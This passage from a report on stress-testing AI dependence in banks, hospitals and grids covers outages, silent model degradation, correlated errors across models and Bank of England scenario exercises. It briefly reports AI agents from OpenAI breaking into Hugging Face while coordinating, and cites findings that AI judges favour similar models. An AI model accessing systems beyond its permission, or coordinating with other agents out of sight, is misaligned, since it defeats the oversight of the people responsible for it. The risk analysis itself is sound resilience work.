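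If two providers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, demand on the other rises to 140% of its capacity if all the failed provider's demand moves there. Nobody has shown that this kind of overload happened during the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026, so there is not yet a clear precedent for it in AI services.

The AWS outage is the closest precedent for a shortage of AI capacity. For hours, customers who tried to start new servers got error messages about request limits or insufficient capacity. On another service, AWS delayed background jobs so that requests with someone waiting could go first. That rule is reasonable for a company that cannot see what each job is for, but at an AI provider it would put a hospital's overnight batch of referrals behind a student's homework question. A good scenario therefore specifies who gets served first, and customers should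 find out whether their contract gives them any priority.

### A compromised model or tool

An attacker may tamper with a model, a tool connected to it or the text it reads, or steal the passwords a tool uses. The firm then sees a trusted product doing things it has permission to do. Security monitoring is aimed mainly at intruders, so it may not flag this activity.

A compromised AI product can expose all its customers at once. In August 2025, attackers used credentials stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot, to take customer records from more than 700 organisations, Google's security researchers estimate. Unlike an outage, a compromise may also require a firm to switch off a service that still seems to work. If every customer does that on the same afternoon, the precaution causes a sector-wide outage.

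UK financial firms already have material for this kind of test. Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), the body of firms and authorities that simulated a cloud failure in October 2026, has published two severe but plausible cyber scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. CMORG's AI taskforce has also published an agreed baseline for dividing security risks between AI providers and financial firms, which can help a tester decide who should find out first. Both scenarios involve attackers, so testers need other material for AI that fails without an attack.

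### Shared misjudgements and agents that act alike

In all the cases so far, something breaks, changes or is taken away. Many organisations' systems can also make the same mistake because they have shared a flaw from the start. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model with a systematic bias, which would distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once.

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that a widely used algorithm for choosing US patients for extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients. It used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The software worked as designed, so no monitor reported a fault, and there was no earlier version to restore.

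A tester can trigger a mistake shared by many models with an event that none of them has seen. Suppose a government sends every household an emergency payment from a new account. Fraud models from five vendors, all trained on past payments, might block these payments on the same morning. A bank that checked with its competitors would find that their models had blocked the payments too, and might conclude that the payments were suspicious.

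AI agents add the risk that many of them will take similar actions at once. For example, agents ordering supplies for 60 hospitals might all read a report of a possible saline shortage and each order three times the usual amount. Every order would be within the hospital's spending limit and look sensible to the manager who reviews it. Together, the orders would empty the warehouse and cause the shortage, and hospitals that use no agents would run out too. Hospitals would not detect the problem through monitoring because each checks only its own orders.

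There is little precedent for AI agents doing this in a critical service. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had been communicating with one another, which the hospitals' agents never do. A closer parallel is the simpler automation involved in the AWS outage. Automatic health checks failed on machines that were working but had not yet received their network settings. Other controls reacted by taking healthy capacity out of service, which caused more connection errors until engineers switched off the automatic response.

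### A day with a degraded model

A written scenario should set out what happens and what each party knows at the time. In one invented example, Company A installs memory-saving software on its servers at 02:00 on a Tuesday. A bug makes the company's model ignore the middle of long documents, while short ones are unaffected.

Three organisations depend on the model. A bank uses it to read customers' payment histories and flag possible fraud. A grid operator buys demand forecasts from a vendor that uses the model to read weather bulletins. The hospital group from the previous section uses it, through another vendor, to sort 900 referrals a day. The group receives about 90 referrals an hour between 08:00 and 18:00, of which nine are urgent. The model now marks half of the urgent referrals as routine because their letters tend to be long.

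| Time | Company A | Bank | Hospital group | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Installs the software; its tests, mostly short, all pass | Notices nothing | Tool is idle | Notices nothing |
| 08:00 | Speed and error rates are normal | Fraud alerts are a third below average | Nurses see four or five urgent cases an hour | Demand matches the forecast |
| 09:00 | Sees a few complaints online, as on most days | Staff catch up on old alerts | Nurses call it a quiet morning | Notices nothing |
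| 10:00 | Support staff ask users for examples | Managers credit last month's fraud campaign | Manager sends two nurses to help on a ward | Notices nothing |
| 11:00 | Complaints have doubled | First customers report stolen money | Notices nothing | Receives an evening forecast that is 600 megawatts too low, because the model skipped a paragraph about thick cloud |
| 12:00 | Blames a popular post for the complaints | Suspects a new kind of scam | A family doctor phones about a patient marked routine; a clerk corrects that case | Plans the evening around the forecast |
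| 13:00 | Starts an investigation | Tightens its rules and delays thousands of genuine payments | A second doctor phones | Notices nothing |
| 14:00 | An engineer reproduces the fault with a long document | Learns that two other banks have the same problem | Manager suspects the tool and leaves the vendor a message | Notices nothing |
| 15:00 | Begins to restore the old software and posts a notice about "some long requests" | Reads the notice and makes the connection | Waits for the vendor, which has read the notice | Does not follow Company A's notices |
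| 16:00 | Announces that the fault is over | Starts to recheck the day's payments | Learns that it must re-sort 720 referrals | Notices nothing |
| 17:00 | Starts to write its report | Relaxes the tighter rules | Nurses begin with the longest letters | Solar output falls and demand on the grid exceeds the forecast |
| 18:00 | Answers questions from large customers | Estimates its losses | Still finding urgent cases | Calls on reserve power stations to cover 600 megawatts |
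| 19:00 | Publishes the start time of the fault | Informs its regulator | Calls in extra staff | Forecast vendor's email explains the error |

At first, fewer fraud alerts and a short urgent queue look like good news, so nobody has a reason to investigate, and the hospital gives away some of the staff it will need later. The bank then tries to solve the wrong problem by tightening its rules, which delays genuine payments and does not restore the missing histories.

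Harm can also continue after the fault is fixed. The grid operator's trouble starts an hour after Company A's repair, because the operator planned the evening around a forecast made at 11:00. By 16:00 the hospital group's routine cases include about 36 urgent patients, roughly nine of whom have already waited longer than the six-hour limit. At 250 referrals a day, the nurses would need almost three days to re-sort all 720 by hand. The repaired model could re-sort the letters in minutes, but the nurses would have to be willing to trust it that afternoon.

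Company A knows the cause at 14:00, but the grid operator hears nothing until 19:00 because the information comes through a vendor. In an exercise, each participant should therefore receive only their own column of the table. The 12 hours Company A takes to find the fault is also optimistic, since the faults of 2025 and 2026 took Anthropic weeks to resolve.

### Choosing a small set

Few organisations can test all of these events, and three outages of different lengths would mostly test the same defences. A small set of scenarios is more useful if they differ in who notices the disruption, what ends it and whether switching to another provider would help.

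| Scenario | Do ordinary alarms go off? | Does a second provider help? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean outage | Yes | Yes, if it is independent | The provider's repair |
| Silent degradation | No | Yes, once someone notices | Repair, then rechecking past outputs |
| Changed behaviour | No | Usually | Return to the old version |
| Withdrawn access | Only when access stops | Yes, unless the ban covers it | A new supplier or a settlement |
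| Rationed capacity | Sometimes | No, because it is the one overloaded | Lower demand |
| Compromise | Rarely | Yes, if the tools are separate | Shutdown and clean-up |
| Shared misjudgement | No | Often not | People overruling the models |
| Agents acting alike | No | No | Limits or a halt on the agents |

For most sectors, four scenarios would cover much of this. The first is an outage that turns into rationing halfway through, which tests both in one session. The second is silent degradation, which can be triggered by a behaviour change. The third is withdrawn access, which works better as a discussion than as a timed exercise because it tests decisions that take weeks. The fourth should be either a shared misjudgement or similar actions by agents, depending on how much autonomy AI systems have, according to the sector's records. Compromise can go into the cyber exercises many firms already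 run.

If an organisation can run only one scenario, silent degradation is probably the best choice. Once participants discover the fault, they have to take the model out of service, so the exercise also tests the fallback they would use in an outage.

Testers may disagree about which scenarios are plausible. A precedent makes a scenario easier to defend, but testers who require one will leave out any scenario in which agents act alike until one has occurred. A fairer rule is that each step must be possible with systems already in use, and that an engineer from the provider and a staff member from the affected service should both look for the least plausible step.

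A reverse stress test can then reveal gaps in the chosen set of scenarios. It starts from a service failure, such as 50 urgent patients missing same-day review, and works back to the events that would cause it. If staff can think of a sequence of events that none of the scenarios covers, the set needs changing.

### Adding a heatwave

An AI fault that is harmless in normal conditions may be dangerous when a service is already under strain. On 19 July 2022, during record heat in England, the data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital trust, overheated and failed. Google and Oracle had cooling failures at London data centres on the same day. The heat increased demand for care and damaged the computers that hospitals needed to provide it, so a tester should not treat a heatwave and a computer failure as independent events.

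The same strain can change the result of the invented day. On the mild Tuesday, demand peaks at 40,000 megawatts and the operator has 1,500 in reserve, so an error of 600, or 1.5%, costs some money but causes no power cuts. In a heatwave with heavy air conditioning use, demand might reach 46,000 megawatts and leave only 500 in reserve. The same 1.5% error would then be 690 megawatts, more than the reserve can cover. The actual error would probably be larger, because a forecasting model's training data includes few days that hot.

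Testers should run the heatwave alone, the AI fault alone and then the two together. If the hospital group exceeds its impact tolerance in the heatwave alone, testers cannot tell from the combined run whether the AI fault made the difference. One added strain is usually enough. If testers also add a strike and a flood, participants can dismiss a bad result by calling the scenario absurd.

Long faults are much more likely than short ones to coincide with a strain such as a heatwave. If a region has one ten-day heatwave a year and a fault begins on a random day, a one-day fault has about a 3% chance of overlapping with the heatwave. A fault that lasts seven weeks, as the Claude Code problems did, has about a 16% chance. The case for adding a heatwave to the scenario is therefore strongest for silent degradation, which can go unnoticed for weeks.

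## Setting how many systems fail, how badly and for how long

Testers have very little history to help them decide how many organisations a fault in a language model affects, how many decisions go wrong and how long this lasts, because critical services have relied on these models for only a few years. By contrast, they can set the severity of a storm or a recession from decades of records.

### Failures that strike together

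Nuclear engineers have long had to plan for joint failures of backup pumps and generators, since one maintenance mistake can disable several at once. In 1975 K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model, perhaps the most common way to allow for such shared causes, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. It splits each unit's chance of failure, *Q*, into two parts:

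$$Q = (1-\beta)\,Q + \beta\,Q$$

β is the share of a unit's failures that have a common cause and affect every unit in the group at once. The remaining failures affect one unit alone.

Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and β, the share of each firm's failures that come from a cause shared by all ten, is 0.2. The chance that all ten fail together is about 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%, or once in 500 years. If their failures were independent, the chance would be 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. Each firm fails once a century on average in both cases. Years in which no firm fails are slightly more common with the shared cause (92.1% of years, against 90.4%), so a run of years without failures is poor evidence that β is low.

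Adding more firms doesn't reduce the risk they share. With 1,000 firms instead of ten, the chance that all of them fail is still 0.2%. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach the same result for AI agents built on one model. They call their numbers illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem.

Engineers choose β by expert judgement, from a checklist or from failure records. One widely used checklist gives 1% to 10% for sensors, and an older one goes up to 30% if every aspect of design and operation gets the worst score. The example's value of 0.2, or 20%, would therefore be high for sensors. For AI, the right value depends on the map of dependencies. If ten firms' products all call one model and none has an independent backup, β is close to 1 for outages of that model.

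β for ordinary outages is probably much lower between providers. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, lists 709 disruptions of 1 to 24 hours at 17 model developers between January 2025 and October 2026, with an average length of 3.6 hours. Of these, 668 fell within a 15,600-hour period and covered 2,215 different hours. At the average length they would have totaled about 2,440 hours, so roughly 220 hours overlapped. Coincidence alone would produce about 170 hours of overlap if the 17 developers were equally reliable, and somewhat less if a few had most of the outages. But the count excludes disruptions longer than a day, which matter most for a stress test.

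The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared failure hits every unit. Many AI faults hit only some units, as Anthropic's did in 2025. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes an alternative, the alpha-factor model, which counts how many units each failure event disabled. If a group of three providers has 20 failure events, of which 16 hit one provider, three hit two and one hits all three, the alpha factors are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. This model is more realistic, but it needs a record of shared failures. According to the handbook, the beta-factor model is still useful where such records are scarce, as they are for AI.

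### How alike language models' mistakes are

Researchers can test whether different models give the same wrong answers, which outage records cannot show, by putting the same questions to many models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Shared wrong answers were more common between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

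One pair of models, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. A tester could use the same comparison to look for shared models that vendors have not disclosed.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so error doesn't account for the whole gap.

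Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. When nine models were used as judges, each gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for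 accuracy. An AI checker may therefore miss errors even when it runs on a different model from the one it checks.

Models' errors are also correlated when they make numerical estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on rough estimates. At that level, averaging 30 models reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

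Voting among models can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Two models may fail the same questions simply because the questions are hard, so the similar failures behind many of these figures do not prove a link. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that much of the apparent correlation between models disappears once the baseline allows for difficulty. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for wrong answers that attract most models and still found some excess agreement across 38 models and ten benchmarks. On a scale where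 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar patterns of text and 0.09 for the least similar. Whether two models' answers had similar meanings made almost no difference, so a buyer cannot pick an independent backup just by checking that its sample answers differ in meaning.

This objection affects only some of a tester's decisions. If an unusual event is hard for every model, all the firms fail at the same time, whatever the reason. The correction matters more when a firm asks whether a different vendor would have helped.

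All these correlations also compare only two models at a time, so they don't determine how often three or more are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. With the same correlations between pairs, exactly two could instead be wrong on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest, so the three would never all be wrong together.

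Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. Chen's explanation is that every model fails on a few questions and the models err separately on the rest, which resembles the beta-factor model. In a set of 79 science questions, every model missed the same ten when the models had to write their own answers, but no question was missed by every model in multiple-choice form. These counts are small, but they suggest that multiple-choice tests understate joint failure in work such as summarising a patient's letter.

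Using different systems helps even when they sometimes fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write 48 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. When the versions voted in groups of three, average failures still fell from 387 to 131.

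### From benchmarks to services

None of these measurements gives a tester β directly. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of cases and both wrong on 1%. When one fails, the other also fails 20% of the time, which is the kind of figure β requires. Kim and colleagues measure only how often the wrong answers match within that 1%, and this rate could be 10% or 90% without changing the 20%.

Benchmarks also test models under ordinary conditions, while a stress test concerns a sudden rise in errors above the usual rate, which is already part of a bank's normal losses. Products can also behave differently from the bare models they use. Two banks' errors may overlap less than a benchmark would predict if they use the same model with different instructions and different limits for blocking a payment, or more if they feed the same faulty credit data to different models.

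To measure this better, testers would run a few hundred of the sector's own past cases, plus some deliberately strange ones, through each vendor's complete product and count the cases that every product gets wrong. If they find none among 300 cases, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 1%.

Testing a range is usually more practical. In the earlier example of ten firms, six bought fraud screening that ran on model P and four bought screening that ran on model Q. Testers could run a silent fault that hits only the six firms using model P, then those six plus two of the others, then all ten. If the sector would need the same manual capacity in each case, testers don't need to determine the exact correlation.

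### Why downtime is not enough

The severity of a fault can be judged only against how much disruption the service can tolerate. The impact tolerances of UK financial firms must include a length of time, such as four hours without payments, and firms can add other measures. Regulators require firms to stay within these tolerances under severe but plausible scenarios.

A tolerance measured only in hours of downtime does not account for wrong output. If a lender's model makes 50,000 decisions a day and its error rate rises from 1% to 4% for six days before staff find out, it makes 1,500 extra errors a day, or 9,000 in total, with no downtime. A four-hour outage would breach a three-hour tolerance but delay only about 8,300 decisions if they were spread evenly over the day, and the lender could work through them that evening.

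In July 2026, Shelby published five steps for bringing AI into existing resilience rules. A firm first maps which AI each of its important services uses. Second, it sorts each use by how critical it is and by whether the firm could replace it, continue in a reduced form, or do neither. Third, it sets its tolerances, including the proposed tolerance for correctness. Fourth, it funds and practises its fallbacks. Finally, it adds up its exposure to each provider across all its services.

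The sorting step can expose a risk that a check of the model's accuracy would miss. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces its rules for monitoring transactions with an AI model and then scraps the rules. The model may be more accurate, but the service now has no fallback, which puts it in the highest of four risk tiers. A chatbot backed by a staffed call centre is in the second tier, but moves to a higher one if the firm cuts the call centre's staff.

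The proposal has no numerical thresholds, but the lender could set one. If it decides to accept at most 3,000 extra errors, it has two days to find a fault that adds 1,500 a day. Suppose staff check 200 random decisions each day and raise an alarm if six or more are wrong. At the usual 1% error rate, they would have a false alarm about once every two months. If the fault raised the rate to 4%, they would have an 81% chance of catching it on the first day and a 97% chance of catching it by the end of the second.

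This works only if staff can recognise a wrong decision the same day. A lender may not discover that a loan was a mistake until the borrower defaults a year later. Shelby also concedes that firms will find it hard to monitor a model they access through an outside provider, which may change it without notice.

The threshold should also depend on the fallback. If staff working by hand make errors in 5% of cases, a lender that switches to them when the model's error rate reaches 4% will make more errors. A hospital needs separate limits for referrals wrongly marked urgent and those wrongly marked routine, because the first error wastes a nurse's time, while the second can mean a patient misses a same-day review.

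The framework's largest gap, which Shelby acknowledges, is that it mainly applies to one firm at a time. Nine thousand wrong decisions may be tolerable at one lender, but if ten lenders share the model, all of them may refuse the same applicant. Only someone who can combine the firms' figures can set a limit for such shared errors. Still, the central idea is sound, and firms can adopt it now because UK rules already allow measures other than time.

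### Severity with little history

Past incidents can supply some of the numbers, provided testers take each number from an event that resembles that part of the scenario.

| Number to set | A precedent | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an outage | AWS in 2025, about 14 and a half hours | The fault was in ordinary cloud software |
| Share of requests affected | Claude in 2025, 16% for one model in the worst hour | Some users got far more bad answers than others |
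| Time to find and fix wrong output | Claude Code in 2026, seven weeks | Programmers may notice faults sooner than hospital staff |
| Recovery by hand | CrowdStrike in 2024, over two days for 8% of timed hospital disruptions | Staff had to repair machines, not recheck past decisions |

Even cloud outages are an imperfect guide to AI outages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, reports significant differences in how long engineers took to contain the two kinds of incident.

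Where no precedent fits, testers must ask experts. They should question each expert separately before any group discussion, so that the others do not simply adopt the most senior person's guess. They should ask for ranges that the expert is 90% sure contain the answer, and include some questions that the testers already know the answers to. If an expert's ranges contain the right answer to only half of those questions, testers should widen that expert's other ranges. An engineer from the provider can estimate how long a fault would take to find, but a nurse can better estimate how long a ward could cope.

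Testers also need to judge whether a combination of numbers is plausible. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, proposed a method for bank portfolios. They measured how far a scenario *r* lies from average conditions *μ*, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(r) = \sqrt{(r-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r-\mu)}$$

Here Σ records how much each factor normally varies and how the factors move together. A larger distance means a less plausible scenario. The tester sets a maximum distance, and a computer searches within it for the most damaging scenario. This avoids both impossible scenarios and the common mistake of picking a dramatic event that does little harm.

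For example, suppose the error rates of two fraud models each rise by two standard deviations, or twice their usual variation. If the two rates normally move independently, the distance is 2.8. If their correlation is 0.6, the distance falls to 2.2, so the joint rise is more plausible. With the same correlation, the distance is 4.5 if one rate rises by two standard deviations and the other falls by two.

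The method needs a good record of how the factors behave, and a provider can make the record for an AI model obsolete by replacing the model. It also relies on correlations between pairs of factors, and Chen showed that these can miss a failure that hits everything at once. Testers can use it with more confidence for the conditions around an AI fault, such as temperature and electricity demand. Breuer and colleagues also showed that when a tester has fixed only some factors, the most plausible way to complete the scenario is to set the others to their expected values given the fixed ones. In a heatwave scenario, electricity demand should therefore be at its expected level for a heatwave, not its annual average.

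### Working backwards from a failure

In a reverse stress test, testers start from the failure and work out what size and length of fault would cause it, so they do not have to guess the severity first. Bank regulators already use the method to ask what would make a bank's business fail.

The invented hospital group receives 900 referrals a day, 90 of them urgent, and its nurses check only the referrals that the AI tool marks urgent.

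1. **Choose the failure.** The group decides that it could not accept 50 urgent patients missing same-day review because of one undetected fault.
2. **Find the faults that are large enough.** The tool would have to mark 56% of urgent referrals as routine for one day, or 10% for just under six days. The hospitals would probably notice the first fault within hours, so the testers pursue the second.
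3. **Ask why nobody would notice for six days.** By then 54 patients would have missed their review. If one family doctor in ten phoned to complain, the group would receive about five calls, spread over four hospitals. Each clerk would correct one case and see no pattern.
4. **Look for a cause.** One in ten referrals arrives as a scan, and the tool reads only the first page of scans. A new national referral form moves the warning signs to the second page. The vendor's engineer confirms that this could happen with the current software.
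5. **Check the substitutes.** The older version of the model reads scans in the same way. The nurses can sort 250 referrals a day, so rechecking the 4,900 marked routine would take them about 20 days, even if they did nothing else.
6. **Ask who else would be affected.** Every hospital in the country receives the new form. If other vendors' tools also skip the second page, hospitals with no supplier in common would fail in the same week.

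The testers began with only an outcome and now have a scenario with a size, a length and a cause. They can also see where a small change would stop the failure early. If nurses checked 50 randomly chosen routine referrals a day, they would have an 81% chance of finding at least one misplaced urgent patient within three days. By then, 27 patients would have missed their review instead of 54.

Working backwards does not give the probability of the chain, and a group will find only causes that its members can imagine. The hospital's managers, for example, might never have thought of the form. It helps to give the same failure to separate groups, such as clerks, nurses and the vendor's engineers, and compare the causes they propose.

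## Testing the financial system

Financial regulators already run three kinds of stress test that could include a failure of AI. Capital tests estimate whether banks could absorb the losses from a deep recession. Market-wide tests estimate what would happen to prices if many firms reacted to the same shock and then to one another. Operational tests examine whether payments and trades would still go through after a computer failure or an attack.

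In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) described four ways AI could threaten financial stability, each suited to a system-wide stress test or scenario exercise.

| FPC channel | Example of a failure | Test that could include it |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' and insurers' financial decisions | Many lenders' credit models misjudge the same borrowers | Capital |
| Financial markets | Trading systems read the same news and sell together | Market-wide |
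| AI service providers | Several banks lose one provider on the same day | Operational |
| Cyber threats | Attackers use AI to find weaknesses faster | Operational |

### Recessions and shared credit models

A capital test starts with an economic scenario, usually several years of rising unemployment and falling house prices. The bank or its regulator estimates how many borrowers would default and how much the bank would lose on each loan. They subtract these losses from the bank's capital and add the income it would still earn. They then divide the remaining capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. The bank passes if this ratio stays above a set minimum.

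Suppose a bank has lent £100 billion and has £9 billion of capital against £60 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 15%. In the scenario, 5% of its loans default and it loses 40% of the value of each, or £2 billion. Earnings of £0.5 billion offset part of the loss, leaving £7.5 billion of capital. Its remaining loans become riskier, which raises its risk-weighted assets to £65 billion. The ratio falls to 11.5%, well above a minimum of, say, 8%.

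Now suppose the bank approved those loans with an AI model that overrates people with irregular incomes, and 8% of the loans would actually default. The bank would lose £3.2 billion and its ratio would fall to 9.7%, still a pass. But if ten such banks used the same model, they would together lose an extra £12 billion and discover it during the same recession. A bank would have to cut its risk-weighted assets by about £10 billion, or 16%, to return to 11.5% by lending less. All ten banks could therefore pass the test while households and companies struggled to borrow.

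The usual test could easily miss this error, because a bank may use the same model's risk scores to estimate its losses in the recession. A regulator's estimate would help only if it did not start from those scores too. Testers could instead run the recession twice, the second time with a higher default rate at every bank that shares the model. They have little evidence on how much higher to set the rate, but they can calculate what rate would bring a bank down to the 8% minimum. For the invented bank, that rate is about 10.8% of loans, and credit experts can then discuss whether a faulty model could more than double the expected rate.

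### The gilt crisis and the test that followed

Capital tests typically leave out firms' effects on one another, and a crisis in 2022 showed how much these effects can matter. Many UK pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow money to hold more government bonds (gilts) than their investors' cash would buy. In September 2022, gilt prices fell sharply after the government announced large tax cuts. Lenders demanded more collateral from the funds. The funds sold gilts to raise it, which pushed prices down further. LDI funds and pension schemes sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks, and the Bank of England had to buy gilts itself.

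That crisis and the rush for cash at the start of the Covid pandemic led the Bank to launch its first system-wide exploratory scenario in June 2023. The Bank of England (2024) recruited around 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade. Those taking part accounted for over 60% of gilt trading. The exercise had four main steps:

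1. The Bank collected data on the firms' exposures and designed a ten-day shock. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield on corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted.
2. In the first round, funds and insurers reported day by day what they would lose, sell and try to borrow. Banks reported what they would buy and whom they would lend to.
3. The Bank scaled up the answers to the whole market and looked for plans that did not fit together.
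4. It worsened the scenario to reflect the firms' combined actions, then asked in a second round how their plans would change.

The gilt market absorbed sales of about £4.7 billion by firms other than banks. Banks and hedge funds bought most of these gilts, but this used up 70% of what banks were willing to hold at the going price. Another £0.5 billion of sales of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

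Sterling corporate bonds did much worse. Pension schemes, insurers, investment funds and banks wanted to sell roughly £7.5 billion of them, while banks were willing to take about £4 billion onto their books. Five banks accounted for 85% of that £4 billion. About £3 billion of sell orders went unfilled. In the second round the Bank lowered prices further, and about £2 billion still went unfilled. The Bank calls this a "jump to illiquidity", in which firms want to sell so much faster than others will buy that prices have to drop abruptly before trading can continue.

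Part of this selling resulted from a rule meant to fix the gilt market, which after 2022 required LDI funds to hold larger buffers of collateral. In the scenario, the funds used their buffers and then asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion to refill them, and many schemes raised the money by selling corporate bonds. Although no AI was involved, fund managers with authority to sell a scheme's assets were in effect carrying out a simple program, because they had to follow a list agreed in advance and had very little discretion to stop when prices fell.

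The exercise also measured how far funds had overestimated their access to cash. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds, as a way to raise cash urgently. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more.

### Adding AI traders to a market-wide test

A less prominent result may matter more for AI. Clearing houses use models to calculate the deposit, called initial margin, that each trader must pay. The banks that deal with them directly had to predict how much more they would pay during the shock, and the median prediction was nine times the clearing house's own figure. The banks had assumed that deposits would rise as much as in recent crises, but the clearing houses' models already used data from those crises. This time the banks erred on the safer side by overestimating, but the models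 they mispredicted are far simpler than an AI trading agent.

Firms could run their trading agents on the scenario and submit the resulting orders instead of filling in a questionnaire about the agents. The 2023 design would need some changes, because the Bank gave participants a daily narrative and price paths for around 40 market variables. That is enough for a risk manager, but an agent that trades on news would also need news articles, company announcements and other traders' orders, and it might act hundreds of times on the scenario's first day. After each run, the testers would work out how the combined orders moved prices and run all the agents again.

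This would also help keep results up to date. The Bank took 17 months from launching the exercise to publishing its final report. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market in October 2023, the starting point for the scenario, but about a year later they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock, combined with a 10% cut in banks' repo lending to hedge funds, could by then have caused up to £5 billion of extra gilt sales, more than doubling the sales in the exercise. Firms can replace a trading model in much less than 17 months, so a test of AI traders would need to be repeated often.

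AI could also make a crash less severe by bringing in buyers sooner. Participants said bargain hunters might take weeks or months to buy corporate bonds because they need time to study the companies, many need to borrow, few keep spare cash, and some have client contracts that prevent sudden purchases. An AI system could cut the research to minutes, but the other obstacles would remain. A fair test would therefore let AI systems buy as well as sell, subject to the limits their firms face.

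The Bank of England has not yet run such a test. Its second system-wide exercise, on private markets, uses a five-year global recession (*Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, 2026). That timescale is poorly suited to finding a crash that AI agents cause in an afternoon. Yet in November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous AI could amplify volatility and cash shortages as its use spreads in trading, payments and investment services, according to Business Quarter.

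### A formula for extra losses

In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen try to calculate how much AI could amplify a market shock. They describe a market in which AI-driven investors receive similar signals, including similar errors. If a shared error makes them sell, the price falls. The lower price can then reduce the asset's underlying value, for example by making it harder for a company to borrow. AI models retrained on the new data make more pessimistic forecasts, and their users sell again.

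Each round is *r* times the size of the one before, so the total effect is the first round multiplied by

$$M = 1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The value of *r* depends on four quantities:

$$r = \frac{\phi\,\rho\,\beta}{\lambda'}$$

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the correlation between their signals, and β is how strongly a change in price feeds back into the asset's underlying value. λ′ measures how far trading moves the price. Meng and Chen estimate that *r* lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives an *M* of 1.18 to 1.54. Losses in extreme events would then be 18% to 54% larger than without the feedback.

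The paper applies the multiplier to losses, but the same arithmetic can illustrate a chain of sales. If the first sale is £2 billion and *r* is 0.35, the next three rounds are £0.7 billion, £0.25 billion and £0.09 billion, and the total approaches £3.1 billion. If *r* is 0.15, the total is about £2.4 billion.

A fixed *r* leaves out the kind of cliff edge that the Bank found in corporate bonds. Suppose banks would buy up to £4 billion of bonds and there are no other buyers. If the first sale is £2 billion, total sales stay below that limit whether *r* is 0.15 or 0.35. A first sale of £3 billion grows to £3.5 billion if *r* is 0.15, which the banks can absorb, but to £4.6 billion if *r* is 0.35. The last £0.6 billion then has no buyer at the going price, and a price collapse could cause far more damage than the multiplier predicts. A tester should therefore look for the value of *r* at which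 sales would exceed what the market can absorb.

### How firm the estimate is

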